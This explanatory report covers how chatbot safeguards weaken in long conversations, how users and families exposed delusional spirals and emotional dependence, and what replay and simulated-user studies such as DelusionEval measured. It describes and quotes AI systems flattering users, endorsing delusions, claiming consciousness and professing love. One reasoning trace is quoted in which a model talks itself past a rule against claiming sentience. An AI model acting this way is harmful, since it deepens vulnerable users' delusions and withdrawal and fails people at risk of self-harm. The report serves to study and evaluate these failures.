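# Chatbot failures in long conversations that users found before developers' tests did

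## What counts as a failure of long conversations, and how are chatbots tested?

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The best known, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models, which are programs that learn to continue any text they receive by training on very large amounts of text. People use chatbots for work and study, and many also talk to them about their lives. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a survey of 2,028 people in the UK in which 33% had used an AI assistant for emotional support, companionship or social conversation.

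Developers test each new model before release, and many of those tests consist of one message and one reply. Some failures, though, show up mainly in conversations that run to hundreds of messages, sometimes over weeks. These failures involve the chatbot's safeguards, which are the trained behaviours and separate filters that should prevent harmful replies. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows.

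### What the model reads

A turn is one user message together with the chatbot's reply. (Some studies count messages instead, and count both sides, so that twenty messages make about ten turns.)

The model carries nothing over from one turn to the next. OpenAI's developer guide describes each request to a model as "independent and stateless". To continue a conversation, the software resends the earlier text with each new message. On the fiftieth turn, the model writes its reply from an input of fifty user messages and forty-nine of its own replies. Even when OpenAI's servers store the conversation for a developer, the company bills all the earlier text as input again.

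A model's context is everything it reads when it writes a reply. It usually begins with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the developer. Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* compares context to a "working memory" and distinguishes it from the much larger body of text that the model learned from in training. The context window is the maximum length of the context, and a chat product may drop the oldest text when a conversation exceeds it. In a very long conversation, the model may therefore no longer see the beginning, including anything the user disclosed there.

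The chatbot's earlier replies also influence its later ones. If it humours a strange idea at turn 5, that reply is part of the input at every later turn. In a December 2025 post about its users' wellbeing, Anthropic says that a model reads the earlier dialogue as its own and tends to stay consistent with it, "a bit like steering a ship that's already moving". Anthropic was explaining why one of its tests is hard, which is weaker evidence than a measurement, but the explanation is consistent with earlier replies being part of the input.

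Memory, unlike context, is a product feature that carries information from one conversation into later ones. ChatGPT has "saved memories", which are details that the user asks it to keep or that it stores as useful. Since 10 April 2025, according to OpenAI, it has also drawn on all of a user's past conversations. OpenAI's help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, warns that the feature does not retain every detail and that ChatGPT picks out what seems relevant to a reply. Context holds the current conversation word for word, as long as it fits, while memory brings in a selection from other conversations. Opening a new chat clears the context but not the memory, so the user may not be starting afresh. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a separate channel that OpenAI has since added for danger signs. It consists of "safety summaries", short factual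 notes that are kept for a limited time and used only where they bear on a serious safety concern.

### Ratings, safety training and filters

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company turns a raw language model into a chatbot. OpenAI first trains the model on a broad set of ideal answers written by people or existing models. Next, in reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to a prompt, a set of "reward signals" rates them, and training makes highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. One possible source of these signals is the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Anthropic uses a similar process, combining feedback from people with material it generates from its own idea of what Claude's character should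 be.

Safety training uses the same methods for a narrower purpose. Since early 2023 OpenAI has trained its models to withhold instructions for self-harm, respond with sympathy and direct the user to help, which in the United States means the 988 crisis line. With GPT-5, in August 2025, it added safe completions, which trains the model to give a partial or general answer where a detailed one could be dangerous. Training makes some replies more likely and others less likely in a given context, rather than giving the model a rule to look up before it replies, so a different context can change the odds.

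Ratings can also encourage sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. People tend to like agreement, and OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favour more agreeable replies. Flattery is the mildest form of sycophancy, but OpenAI also lists validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Anthropic adds that sycophantic models tend to give up correct positions under pressure. Sycophancy is a nuisance when a user wants praise for a poem, but it is more serious when a user asks whether the neighbours are spying on him, because the answer that pleases him may be the opposite of the true one.

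Developers also add separate filters called classifiers, which are small AI models that scan a conversation for certain kinds of content. Anthropic has one that looks for signs of suicidal thinking and shows a banner with sources of help when it finds them. OpenAI's can block replies that go against the model's safety training. These filters act only when they rate content above a threshold. OpenAI has said that when its filters missed something, it was usually because the classifier underestimated how severe the content was.

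### Three ways a long conversation goes wrong

The simplest failure to define is weakened safeguards, when a model stops doing late in a conversation what it does reliably near the start. For example, a user might write one evening that she would rather not be alive. The chatbot responds with concern, gives her a crisis line number and asks whether there is someone she can call. Three weeks and several hundred messages later, in the same conversation, she writes almost the same sentence. This time the chatbot replies, "That makes sense after the week you've had," and goes back to the cover letter they were working on. Her words have hardly changed, so the difference must come from the context or from chance, since a model's replies vary from one attempt to the next.

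A related problem arises when no single message from the user is alarming. Peart and colleagues give the example of a student who asks for help with coursework and, over a long conversation, occasionally mentions too little sleep, a poor appetite and missed classes. No safeguard has weakened, since none of these messages was enough to trigger one. The user still goes without help, but keeping the model's behaviour consistent would not solve this problem, because the model needs to consider the scattered signs together.

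In a reinforced delusion, the chatbot helps a false belief grow. Suppose a man mentions that he keeps seeing the number 417. The chatbot replies that many people notice such things and asks where he has seen it. He returns with eleven sightings, and the chatbot sorts them by date and calls the spacing "striking". He wonders whether someone is sending him the number. The chatbot answers that this would account for the pattern and offers to help him work out who it might be. Asking a question and sorting a list are ordinary help, and even the last reply might be reasonable if he were plotting a thriller. But the man now has a dated table and what looks like a second opinion to support a belief that has no evidence. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, use the term "delusional spirals" for episodes in which worrying behaviour by the user and by the model reinforce each other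 over time. The press often uses the term "AI psychosis", which is not a diagnosis.

OpenAI has published a smaller example of the same thing. A user cheerfully says he can drive around the clock because he realised, after two nights without sleep, that he is invincible. The company admitted in August 2025 that ChatGPT might not recognise the danger and could subtly reinforce the idea by exploring it with curiosity.

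Emotional dependence is an attachment to a chatbot that displaces other relationships or impairs daily life. Suppose a user writes that he is skipping a friend's birthday because he would rather stay in and talk, and the chatbot replies, "I'd love that. Tell me about your day." The reply is friendly and does no obvious harm on its own, but after forty such evenings his friends have stopped inviting him. OpenAI calls this "emotional reliance", and its post *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) distinguishes healthy use from signs of exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. Heavy use alone does not meet that description. The post also gives an example of the kind of reply OpenAI wants, in which the chatbot tells a user who prefers AI to people that it is there "to add to the good things people give you, not replace them".

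These failures differ in how easily they can be seen in a single reply. When safeguards have weakened, the model departs from its own earlier behaviour, and a reader who sees only the late message and the late reply can often tell that something is wrong. A chatbot that reinforces a delusion or a growing dependence, however, may do harm over a sequence of replies that each look acceptable. Some steps of a spiral are still visible in individual replies, which Moore and colleagues grade for 16 behaviours, including endorsing a delusion and expressing romantic affinity for the user. A single conversation can also contain all three failures, as when a chatbot that has become someone's only confidant agrees with his delusion and then fails to respond to a mention of suicide.

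### Testing one reply, or many

A single-turn test sends a model one message, with no earlier conversation, and grades the reply. Anthropic's set on suicide and self-harm, for example, includes messages that show clear risk, harmless messages such as questions about prevention research, and messages where the user's intent is unclear. The harmless messages test whether the model refuses too much. Another language model usually grades the replies against written criteria, and people check some of its grades.

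Single-message tests have practical advantages, most obviously lower cost. Each test item needs only one reply, and thousands of items can run at the same time. The turns of a conversation have to run in order, and the model rereads the earlier text at each one. If all turns are equally long, the model reads roughly *n*(*n* + 1)/2 turns' worth of text over a conversation of *n* turns. That is 325 for 25 turns, thirteen times as much as for 25 separate messages, and 20,100 for 200 turns. Providers can reduce these totals by reusing earlier computation. Moore and colleagues, who test with real transcripts, kept their main test short partly because longer histories made it significantly more expensive.

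Single-turn tests cost less to run, so they can include more items. In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, Anthropic suggests at least 1,000 distinct items for a simpler single-turn test and at least 100 for a complex multi-turn one. The difference matters when failures are rare. If a model fails once in 200 attempts, a test with 1,000 items will produce about five failures, while a test with 100 items will more likely than not produce none.

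Single-turn tests are also repeatable. Every model, and every new version of a model, gets the same message, so a change in the score reflects the model or chance, not what the user wrote. Single replies are also easier to grade than whole conversations, since a reply either points to help or fails to, but graders can still disagree. Peart and colleagues describe a study in which three psychiatrists rated 360 single replies and agreed poorly, because some put safety first and others gave more weight to engagement or cultural context. Someone who grades a whole conversation faces the same disagreements and must also decide by which turn the chatbot should have changed course.

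Anthropic and OpenAI often test their models without parts of the surrounding product. Anthropic runs its suicide and self-harm tests without Claude's system prompt, to get a clearer view of the model's underlying tendencies. OpenAI runs its main safety tests without its system-level safeguards, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). This is a sensible way to find out whether the trained behaviour is good enough by itself, but the scores describe the model rather than the chatbot people use. The chatbot may do better because of its filters or worse because of its memory.

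A single-turn test has no conversation history. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), which tests chatbots on adolescent mental health scenarios, lists failures that such tests may overlook: missing an escalation, getting worse after a safe first reply, and adjusting poorly to something the user has just disclosed. Multi-turn tests try to catch such failures by grading one or more replies that follow an earlier exchange. A replay test gives the model a recorded conversation and grades its next reply, which is not added to the conversation (Anthropic calls this technique "prefilling"). In a simulated-user test, another model plays the user and responds to what the tested model writes. In *CompanionSafe* (2026), only the model playing the user is told which weakness to probe. Peart and colleagues combine the two approaches by writing the user messages in advance but having the tested model generate its own replies,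 which stay in the conversation.

Tests described as "multi-turn" vary widely in length. The dialogues in *CompanionSafe* stop at seven turns. The scripted conversations of Peart and colleagues run to 25, and the main test of Moore and colleagues uses stretches of up to 20 messages, though they add several hundred more in a separate experiment. Anthropic's simulated users continue for dozens of exchanges. Developers now use multi-turn tests before release. Anthropic lists extended conversations among its safety evaluations, and OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations in which the danger typically can't be recognized from any single message. Anthropic's guidance to outside researchers lists prompts that "only include single-turn conversations" as a common fault.

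## Who noticed these failures first?

Users and their families made most of these failures public in 2025, but there had been earlier warnings. Microsoft described a problem with long chats in February 2023, and a Danish psychiatrist predicted chatbot-fuelled delusions six months later. In 2024 OpenAI reported signs that people were growing attached to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. A fair judgment of the developers depends partly on whether anyone turned those warnings into tests.

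### Bing in February 2023

Early in February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, and opened it to a limited group of preview users in more than 169 countries. Some of them soon posted odd conversations. One user reported a reply that began "You have tried to deceive me, confuse me, and annoy me" and ended "I have been a good Bing", according to the blog Business Communication and Character. Kevin Roose of the New York Times talked with the chatbot for two hours, and TweakTown's *Microsoft tells us why its Bing chatbot went off the rails* describes the results as "disturbing revelations". According to OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023), other researchers and journalists got the chatbot to become "emotional", give away internal information or lose track of the conversation.

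These anecdotes are weak evidence about the effect of conversation length. The blog does not give the length of the "good Bing" exchange, and some of these users were deliberately pushing the chatbot. Microsoft had better evidence because it had data on everyone's sessions. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a 15 February post about the first week of testing, it wrote that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could repeat itself, or users could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or out of keeping with its "designed tone". Microsoft explained that the model could lose track of which question it was answering in a very long session, and that it sometimes took on the tone of the messages it received. Both explanations are plausible for a system that processes the whole conversation before each reply. But Microsoft published no counts or transcripts, so "15 or more" is the company's rule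 of thumb and may not mark a sharp threshold.

Two days later Microsoft limited users to 5 turns per session and 50 per day. In its announcement, also headed *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft said Bing would prompt users to start a new topic after the fifth turn, because clearing the context kept the model from getting confused. It added that the vast majority of users found their answers within 5 turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The session cap was a third of the length at which the company had reported trouble. This crude fix left the model unchanged and stopped users from reaching the part of a conversation where it misbehaved. Many users wanted longer chats back, and the following week Microsoft raised the limits to 6 and 60 and planned to raise the daily limit to 100.

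Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing and Edge*, the post that announced the higher limits, that long and intricate sessions "are not something we would typically find with internal testing". In other words, its testers had not normally held the kind of conversation in which the product failed.

Users found the Bing failures first, but they did so in a preview that Microsoft was running partly for that purpose. Microsoft wrote in its first-week post that the work "can't be done solely in the lab", and it had the cap in place about ten days after launch. The failures were also fairly mild. Microsoft's posts cover confusion and tone, not suicide, delusions or attachment. Another developer who read them in 2023 had good reason to test every safeguard in long conversations, but no proof yet that the important ones would fail.

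### A psychiatrist's prediction

In August 2023, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University Hospital in Denmark, published an editorial about chatbots and delusions in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*. He argued that talking to something that seems alive, while knowing it is a machine, produces a "cognitive dissonance" that could set off psychosis in people already prone to it, and that the danger was greater if the chatbot confirmed far-fetched ideas. *ChatGPT psychosis?* (Dolan, 2025) describes the cases Østergaard invented as illustrations. In one, a user believes that a foreign intelligence agency is spying on him through the chatbot. In another, a user believes that he and ChatGPT have devised a plan to save the planet.

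There were no verified cases at the time. Østergaard had tried the chatbots himself and later described his worry as a "gut feeling" in Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*.

Østergaard's gut feeling was a good one. The planet-saving plan resembles the story of Allan Brooks, a Canadian who became convinced over three weeks with ChatGPT in 2025 that he had created an equation that could bring down the financial system. Østergaard also identified the chatbot's confirming reply, which is central to later explanations of these spirals. He seems to have been less right about who was at risk, since some of the families who came forward in 2025 described relatives with no history of mental illness. Conversation length was not an obvious part of his prediction. In Dolan's account, marathon sessions come up only in the emails that Østergaard later received from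 users, relatives and journalists.

Researchers were slow to test the prediction. Nearly two years later, in July 2025, Østergaard submitted a follow-up called *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions*. By Dolan's account, he was still asking for basic research: verified case reports, interviews with the people affected, and experiments that vary how readily a chatbot agrees with its user. A first version of that experiment could have used a simulated user instead of patients. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, published in 2026, found seven articles on "AI psychosis", six of them conceptual. The seventh, by Yeung and colleagues, used simulated users whose statements became increasingly delusional. The chatbots reinforced the delusions to varying degrees, and were especially likely to do so when the user expressed the belief indirectly.

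Østergaard was writing for clinicians, whom he urged to get to know the technology, and developers may not have read him. OpenAI wrote the next warning itself, so it can't use that excuse.

### OpenAI's warning about attachment

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (8 August 2024), which describes the model's risks and the tests OpenAI ran, has a section on emotional reliance and "anthropomorphization", or treating the model as human. During early testing, OpenAI had noticed users writing to the model in ways that suggested a bond, such as "This is our last day together." The company thought these instances looked benign but wanted to know how such effects might develop over longer periods.

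The rest of the section is perceptive. OpenAI suggested that a social relationship with the model might reduce a person's need for human company, which could help lonely people but harm healthy relationships. It also expected that a model that remembers details about its user would be more compelling and carry more risk of dependence. Eight months later, OpenAI greatly expanded ChatGPT's memory.

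OpenAI's observations complicate the claim that users noticed first, because they came from internal user testing and from red teamers, people a developer recruits to look for a model's faults. More than 100 outside red teamers worked on GPT-4o between March and June 2024. The first ten held only single-turn conversations, but the 65 in each of the last two phases held multi-turn ones, and anthropomorphism was one of their topics. People who talked to the model for more than one turn, with some freedom about what to say, noticed an early sign of the problem.

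OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o includes no score for emotional reliance and no estimate of how many testers wrote this way. OpenAI states only that it intends "to further study" the matter. For other risks, it turned the red teamers' findings into numbers. For example, it reports that GPT-4o correctly refused to identify a speaker from their voice 98% of the time, up from 83% for an earlier version.

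Reliance is harder to measure than a refusal because it develops over weeks and the evidence is partly in the user's life. But the same card shows that OpenAI could study people when it wanted to. It surveyed more than 3,800 participants in the United States to find out whether GPT-4o's voice could change their political opinions, and questioned them again a week later. Persuasion was one of four risks in the company's Preparedness Framework, along with cyberattacks, weapons such as biological ones, and the model's ability to act on its own. A "high" score would have blocked release until OpenAI had reduced the risk. The framework did not cover emotional reliance, so the testers' attachment to the model, however strong, could not have delayed its release under those rules. In any case, the text version was already public when the card came out.

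The card gives no comparable warning about safeguards weakening as conversations get longer. The conditions OpenAI lists in which GPT-4o seemed to become less safe are background noise, echoes, poor audio and interruptions.

### From Reddit to the newspapers

In March 2025 Etienne Brisson, a business coach in Quebec, heard from a relative who believed he had built a sentient, loving AI on top of ChatGPT. Within a week the man had cut off everyone in the family except Brisson. Police found him at home, where he seemed not to have eaten or slept for days, and took him to a psychiatric hospital. When he told the chatbot he would be there for 21 days, it replied, "I haven't left you. And I will never leave you." Patriquin (2025), in *Meet the Quebecer leading the human resistance against AI*, reports the exchange from screenshots his newspaper saw.

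Brisson then did something like a small survey. He wrote two questionnaires and sent them to more than 100 people who had posted in public, mostly on Reddit, about their own or a relative's experience. Ten answered in the first week, and six of those described hospitalizations or deaths. At the end of March he founded the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots and for their families. (Futurism, a technology news site, says he founded it over the summer. Patriquin's date is probably the better one, since he ties it to the relative's hospital stay, which ended in mid-April.)

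A developer who later joined the network searched the web and found hundreds of pages, posts and manifestos by people who seemed to be in similar crises, Futurism reported in 2025. At that point Brisson's form had received more than 50 submissions. Patriquin said the project had documented over 240 cases by November, and the support group had around 200 members when Michigan Public (2026) reported on it in January.

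Brisson had no research training, but he found a pattern in public posts within weeks, and did so months before OpenAI discussed the problem in August. These figures can't show how common the problem is, because he looked for people who had already complained, the accounts are their own, and the number of cases depends partly on how hard his volunteers search.

Relatives did much of the reporting. Someone who believes he has made a historic discovery has no complaint about the chatbot that helped him, and may well give it a thumbs-up, so his wife is more likely to report the problem. Aarhus University notes that the messages Østergaard received came "especially" from relatives. The press stories were similar. Dolan describes a Rolling Stone article in which a teacher's partner came to see ChatGPT as a divine mentor that called him "spiral starchild" and urged him to outgrow his human relationships.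 In the New York Times, an accountant named Eugene Torres told his own story, but only after he had come to doubt what he was reading. He had spent up to 16 hours a day with ChatGPT, which had allegedly described him as a soul planted in a false world and encouraged him to give up his medication.

Coverage rose sharply in late spring, soon after an update to GPT-4o that critics called overly sycophantic. Monthly views of Østergaard's old editorial rose from about 100 to more than 1,300 between May and June, according to Dolan. Human Line had meanwhile begun passing cases to reporters, academics and lawyers. Brooks, who had answered one of Brisson's questionnaires, became Human Line's first employee and one of the plaintiffs in seven lawsuits against OpenAI that autumn.

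### What OpenAI conceded in August 2025

OpenAI published two posts about users in distress that August, a few weeks apart. In the second, on the 26th, it said it had planned to say more after its next major update but was publishing early because of "recent heartbreaking cases", which it did not name.

OpenAI admits that its safeguards work more reliably in "common, short exchanges" and "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". As a conversation grows, the company writes, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade." In the company's example, the chatbot rightly refers a user to a hotline at the first mention of suicidal intent, but much later in a long exchange it "might eventually offer an answer that goes against our safeguards". OpenAI was also looking for ways to make the model respond properly when someone expresses intent in one chat and then opens another, which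 suggests that the model did not yet do so reliably.

That is a substantial concession, because OpenAI identifies length as the problem and blames the trained behaviour rather than unusual users. It is also carefully limited, with no failure rate and no length at which the decline begins, although Microsoft had offered a rough figure for length in 2023. OpenAI's hotline example is hypothetical, but the company acknowledges "moments when our systems did not behave as intended in sensitive situations". It describes the recent cases as people using ChatGPT "in the midst of acute crises", which puts the crisis first and leaves open whether the chatbot made it worse.

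The most important omission is when OpenAI discovered the weakness. Its only account of the discovery is the phrase "We have learned over time," which would fit whether the company found the problem in its own tests a year earlier or learned of it from a grieving family. OpenAI also doesn't say whether its tests before release had included long conversations.

OpenAI made a different concession about delusions, writing that its first protections had "prioritized acute self-harm" and that ChatGPT might miss other kinds of distress. Its example was a sleepless user who thinks he is invincible, but this user reveals the problem in a single message. A single-turn test could have caught that failure if anyone had written one, so the example is evidence of a gap in what OpenAI tested for, and we can learn little from it about long conversations. OpenAI does not acknowledge in the post that ChatGPT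 can build up a false belief over weeks, which is what Brisson's correspondents were describing.

In the post, OpenAI mentioned emotional reliance only as an area it was working on. It claimed that GPT-5, released that month, had made "meaningful improvements" in avoiding unhealthy levels of emotional reliance and had reduced poor responses to mental health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o. The company was evidently measuring at least some of this by then, but it did not explain how, or say whether the figures came from long conversations.

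OpenAI says that in very long sessions ChatGPT "nudges people to take a break", whereas Microsoft had ended the session. A hard cap would have annoyed far more people in 2025, when many used ChatGPT for long pieces of work, but a reminder leaves the decision to a user who may be in no state to make it.

### Prediction, measurement and harm

Delusions are the clearest case of a failure that an expert predicted and that became widely known because it harmed people. The prediction had been public long enough for a developer to test it before releasing GPT-4o. Systematic evidence from patients came after the harm was widely known. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that Østergaard's group screened the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found several for whom chatbot use appeared to have had bad consequences, mostly worsened delusions.

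Of these failures, emotional dependence is the one OpenAI has the best claim to have noticed early, so it perhaps has the least excuse for it. OpenAI saw signs of it in testing, described the risk well and released the model without publishing a measurement. The allegations of serious harm then came from outside. One of the lawyers Brisson contacted in March 2025 was working on a suit alleging that another company, Character AI, caused the death of a 14-year-old boy who had talked to its chatbots for months.

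It is hardest to establish when anyone first noticed that safeguards weaken in long conversations. Microsoft had reported that a chatbot's behaviour could drift in long sessions, but it was describing tone. Nobody in this record predicted that a model would handle a first mention of suicide well and a later one badly. The public learned of this failure from OpenAI, after people had come to harm. OpenAI's account does not show whether it had measured the decline earlier and kept quiet, or had not looked for it.

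## Do safeguards weaken as a conversation grows?

OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, but it gave no failure rate. Outside researchers have since made some measurements. In their tests, a long history made some models less safe and others more careful. The clearest measurement of a safeguard weakening covers only one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and uses the conversations of only six people.

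### Replaying real conversations

Moore and colleagues measured this with DelusionEval, a replay test. They started with the chat logs of 18 people who reported psychological harm, such as delusional thinking, from using chatbots. GPT-4o had written most of the replies. The researchers cut the logs into overlapping stretches of up to 20 messages, searched for stretches in which a behaviour they were studying was especially frequent, and checked these by hand. This left 589 different conversation histories.

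The tested model replies to each user message in a stretch. Before each reply, it reads the old chatbot's earlier answers instead of its own, so every model faces the same messages after the same history. Simulated-user tests can't guarantee this because the simulated user's messages depend on the model's replies. In an example from *Lost in Delusion* (2026), two conversations with the same simulated person had diverged somewhat by turn 13.

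In DelusionEval, GPT-5.1 grades replies for 16 behaviours. Five are sycophantic, such as dismissing evidence against the user's ideas or claiming the user has grand significance. Four are delusional, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient, and three concern the relationship, such as professing love or a unique bond. The remaining four cover whether the chatbot facilitates or discourages self-harm and violence. GPT-5.1 gives each reply a score from 0 to 10, and a cutoff for each behaviour turns the score into a yes or no.

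The grader, GPT-5.1, agrees only moderately with people. Moore and colleagues report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Their main text gives 0.566, but their appendix lists 0.509 for GPT-5.1 and 0.562 for a Gemini model they also tried. GPT-5.1 differed from the human majority in about one case in five, which makes the absolute rates less reliable. These mistakes matter less when comparing short and long histories, provided the grader makes the same ones in both. That isn't certain, because the grader also reads the earlier messages, and a longer history might affect its verdicts too.

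### What 350 more messages changed

Twenty messages are too few to show much about the effect of conversation length. In a separate experiment, the researchers restored up to 400 of the messages that came just before each stretch. They did this only for GPT-5.4, whose runs cost about $1,850, more than half the study's total cost.

The main result is that, in conversations where the user had expressed suicidal thoughts, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm more often when the history was longer. It failed in 30.0% of its replies with the short history and in 41.1% when 350 more messages, or about 175 turns, were added before it. The most recent part of each conversation was unchanged. OpenAI had described this pattern half a year before it released the model.

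The figure rests on only 40 stretches from six people, and probably on fewer at the longest setting, because the researchers kept only items that had 350 earlier messages available. For two of the other behaviours, no items were left at that length. Moore and colleagues published a version of the analysis with a constant set of conversations for delusional replies and for discouraging violence, but not for self-harm. Their scoring formula also counts every reply in a stretch, so some "failures" may be replies to messages that didn't call for discouragement. The rise of 11 points is therefore more informative than either percentage.

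GPT-5.4 also produced more delusional replies and discouraged violence less often as the conversation grew. With every 100 extra messages, relationship behaviours became about 6 percentage points more common and delusional ones about 4 points more common, while the model discouraged harm about 4 points less often. Moore and colleagues could not distinguish the effects on sycophancy and on facilitating harm from zero.

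The null result for harm is easy to understand, since GPT-5.4 almost never facilitated harm in the main test. The null result for sycophancy is more surprising, but the category mixes flattery with ordinary friendliness. One reply counted as sycophantic congratulated a user on 30 days of sobriety. In the main test, GPT-5.4 offered this kind of affirmation in 61.7% of the relevant replies and dismissed evidence against the user's ideas in 0.2%. An average over such different behaviours could stay flat even if the dangerous ones became more common.

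### Separating length from content

A longer history from a delusional spiral also gives the model more bad replies to imitate. To separate the two influences, Moore and colleagues fitted an equation to the scores:

*y* = *a* + *b*(*N*/100) + *c*(*p*/0.1) + error

Here *y* is 1 if a reply shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, *N* is the number of extra messages, and *p* is the share of earlier chatbot replies that already showed the same behaviour. The coefficient *b* estimates the effect of 100 more messages when the old chatbot had misbehaved equally often in both histories. The effects of about 6 and 4 points are estimates of *b*, so imitation of that one behaviour does not fully explain them.

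This control doesn't account for anything the user wrote or for the chatbot's other behaviours. The extra messages come from the same troubled conversation, so a model that reads 350 more of them also reads more of the user's delusions and more of the old chatbot's affection. Isolating the effect of length would require adding 350 messages about something harmless, such as tax returns, which Moore and colleagues did not try. They showed that more of this kind of history makes GPT-5.4 less protective, but it is still unknown whether any long conversation would do the same.

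Replay also has a problem, because GPT-5.4 had to continue each conversation as if it had written an older chatbot's replies. That chatbot, usually GPT-4o, had encouraged the user over hundreds of messages. GPT-5.4 endorsed delusions in only 1.2% of its replies in the main test, so it would probably have said something different early on, and the user might then have answered differently or given up. Moore and colleagues accept that a model may never reach such a point in a normal conversation. It could still do so if a user continued an old chat after the company had switched the model behind it.

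Replaying old conversations may also make a model look safer than the product built on it. The tested models had neither ChatGPT's system prompt nor its memory. When the researchers ran GPT-4o on the old histories, it produced delusional behaviours in 50.3% of replies, against 86.2% in the original transcripts. The missing features might explain part of the gap. But the researchers had picked these conversations because they were bad, and rerunning conversations chosen that way will usually give better results.

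### Newer and larger models are not always safer

The main test uses short histories and covers many more models than the length experiment. Moore and colleagues' results for two of the 16 behaviours show how uneven progress has been.

| Model | Replies endorsing a delusion | Replies discouraging self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 70.0% |
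| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9% | 52.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.2% | 28.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8% | 25.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 5.7% |
| Original transcripts | 85.4% | 28.0% |

GPT-4o endorsed delusions twice as often as the older GPT-4 Turbo, but the later GPT-5.4 almost never did. Among the Claude models, Haiku, the smallest, discouraged self-harm most often, and Opus, the largest, showed relationship behaviours about twice as often as Haiku. The small Qwen model rarely endorsed a delusion but also rarely discouraged self-harm, so avoiding one kind of harm does not make a model safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro discouraged self-harm slightly less often than the original chatbots had in conversations with people who came to harm.

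Extra reasoning before the reply made little difference. In one reasoning trace, the larger Qwen model generated a reminder not to claim to be sentient, then treated the exchange as a role-play in which it could be "alive" through the user's love, and produced a loving reply.

### When more history makes a model safer

Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, gave five models the same conversation history and saw them move in opposite directions. The history came from a conversation with GPT-5 Instant in which one researcher played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn user who comes to believe that the world is a computer simulation. By the end, the chatbot had taken the name "Anima" and claimed to be conscious, and it was helping Lee log evidence for the simulation. The transcript has 116 turns by the researchers' count and about 30,000 tokens (the words and word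 fragments that a model reads).

Each model then received 12 test messages, once with no history, once after the first 50 turns and once after all 116. In one message, Lee wants to stop his psychiatric medication, and in another he plans to cut off his family. People rated the replies from 0 to 3 on risky behaviours, such as accepting the delusion as true, and on safe ones, such as sending Lee to someone who could help.

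GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no conversation history to 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after 116. Its safety score fell from 0.71 to 0.15. With no history, it denied having any consciousness, but after the full transcript it called itself "an emergent mind". Gemini 3 Pro also became riskier. Grok 4.1 Fast was already the riskiest model with no history, and its further change fell just short of statistical significance.

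The safety scores of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant rose significantly as the history grew, and their risk scores stayed low throughout. According to Nicholls and colleagues, the safer models often used the relationship in the transcript, taking responsibility for the earlier replies and then changing course in a way that would be less likely to make Lee feel betrayed.

This makes sense because a conversation history that gives a model a delusion to continue also gives it evidence that the user is unwell. A man who writes that he is cutting off his family might have good reasons, but after 116 turns about the simulation, the same message is much easier to recognise as a symptom. A single-turn test can therefore overrate or underrate a model's safety. It would have missed most of GPT-4o's problem and underrated Claude Opus 4.5.

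The study provides limited evidence about the effect of length itself. It used one transcript, in which Lee's condition worsens over time, so models given more of the history also saw signs of more severe illness. The researchers collected one reply for each combination of model, message and history, though when they repeated two of these combinations five more times, the replies were mostly consistent. The raters did not know which model had written a reply, but they could tell how much history the model had been given.

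GPT-5.2 improved here, while GPT-5.4, a later model from the same company, got worse in DelusionEval. The studies' different baselines may explain this. Nicholls and colleagues compared no history with a long one, whereas Moore and colleagues compared up to 20 messages with several hundred. A model may do better once the first 20 messages reveal the problem, then get worse as the conversation continues. The test messages also differed. Nicholls and colleagues wrote theirs to be clinically alarming, while DelusionEval used whatever the user happened to write next. If that is the reason, safeguards would work best on obviously alarming messages and weaken on the ordinary ones in between. Nobody has tested either explanation directly.

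Both studies test models on conversations containing replies they did not write. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent the same 30 user messages, one a day, to 15 models, which wrote all their own replies. The messages come from a stressed, isolated and sleepless man who slides towards psychosis. Four trained psychology students judged, day by day, whether each model treated his experiences as a possible mental health problem.

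Claude Haiku 4.5 took a clinical view of the man's state on day 3, and Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 did so within the first week. All three then kept to that view most of the time. GPT-4o took until day 22, and four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, never took that view. Both versions of GPT-5.1 eventually settled on it, but neither ever suggested that he step away from the chatbot.

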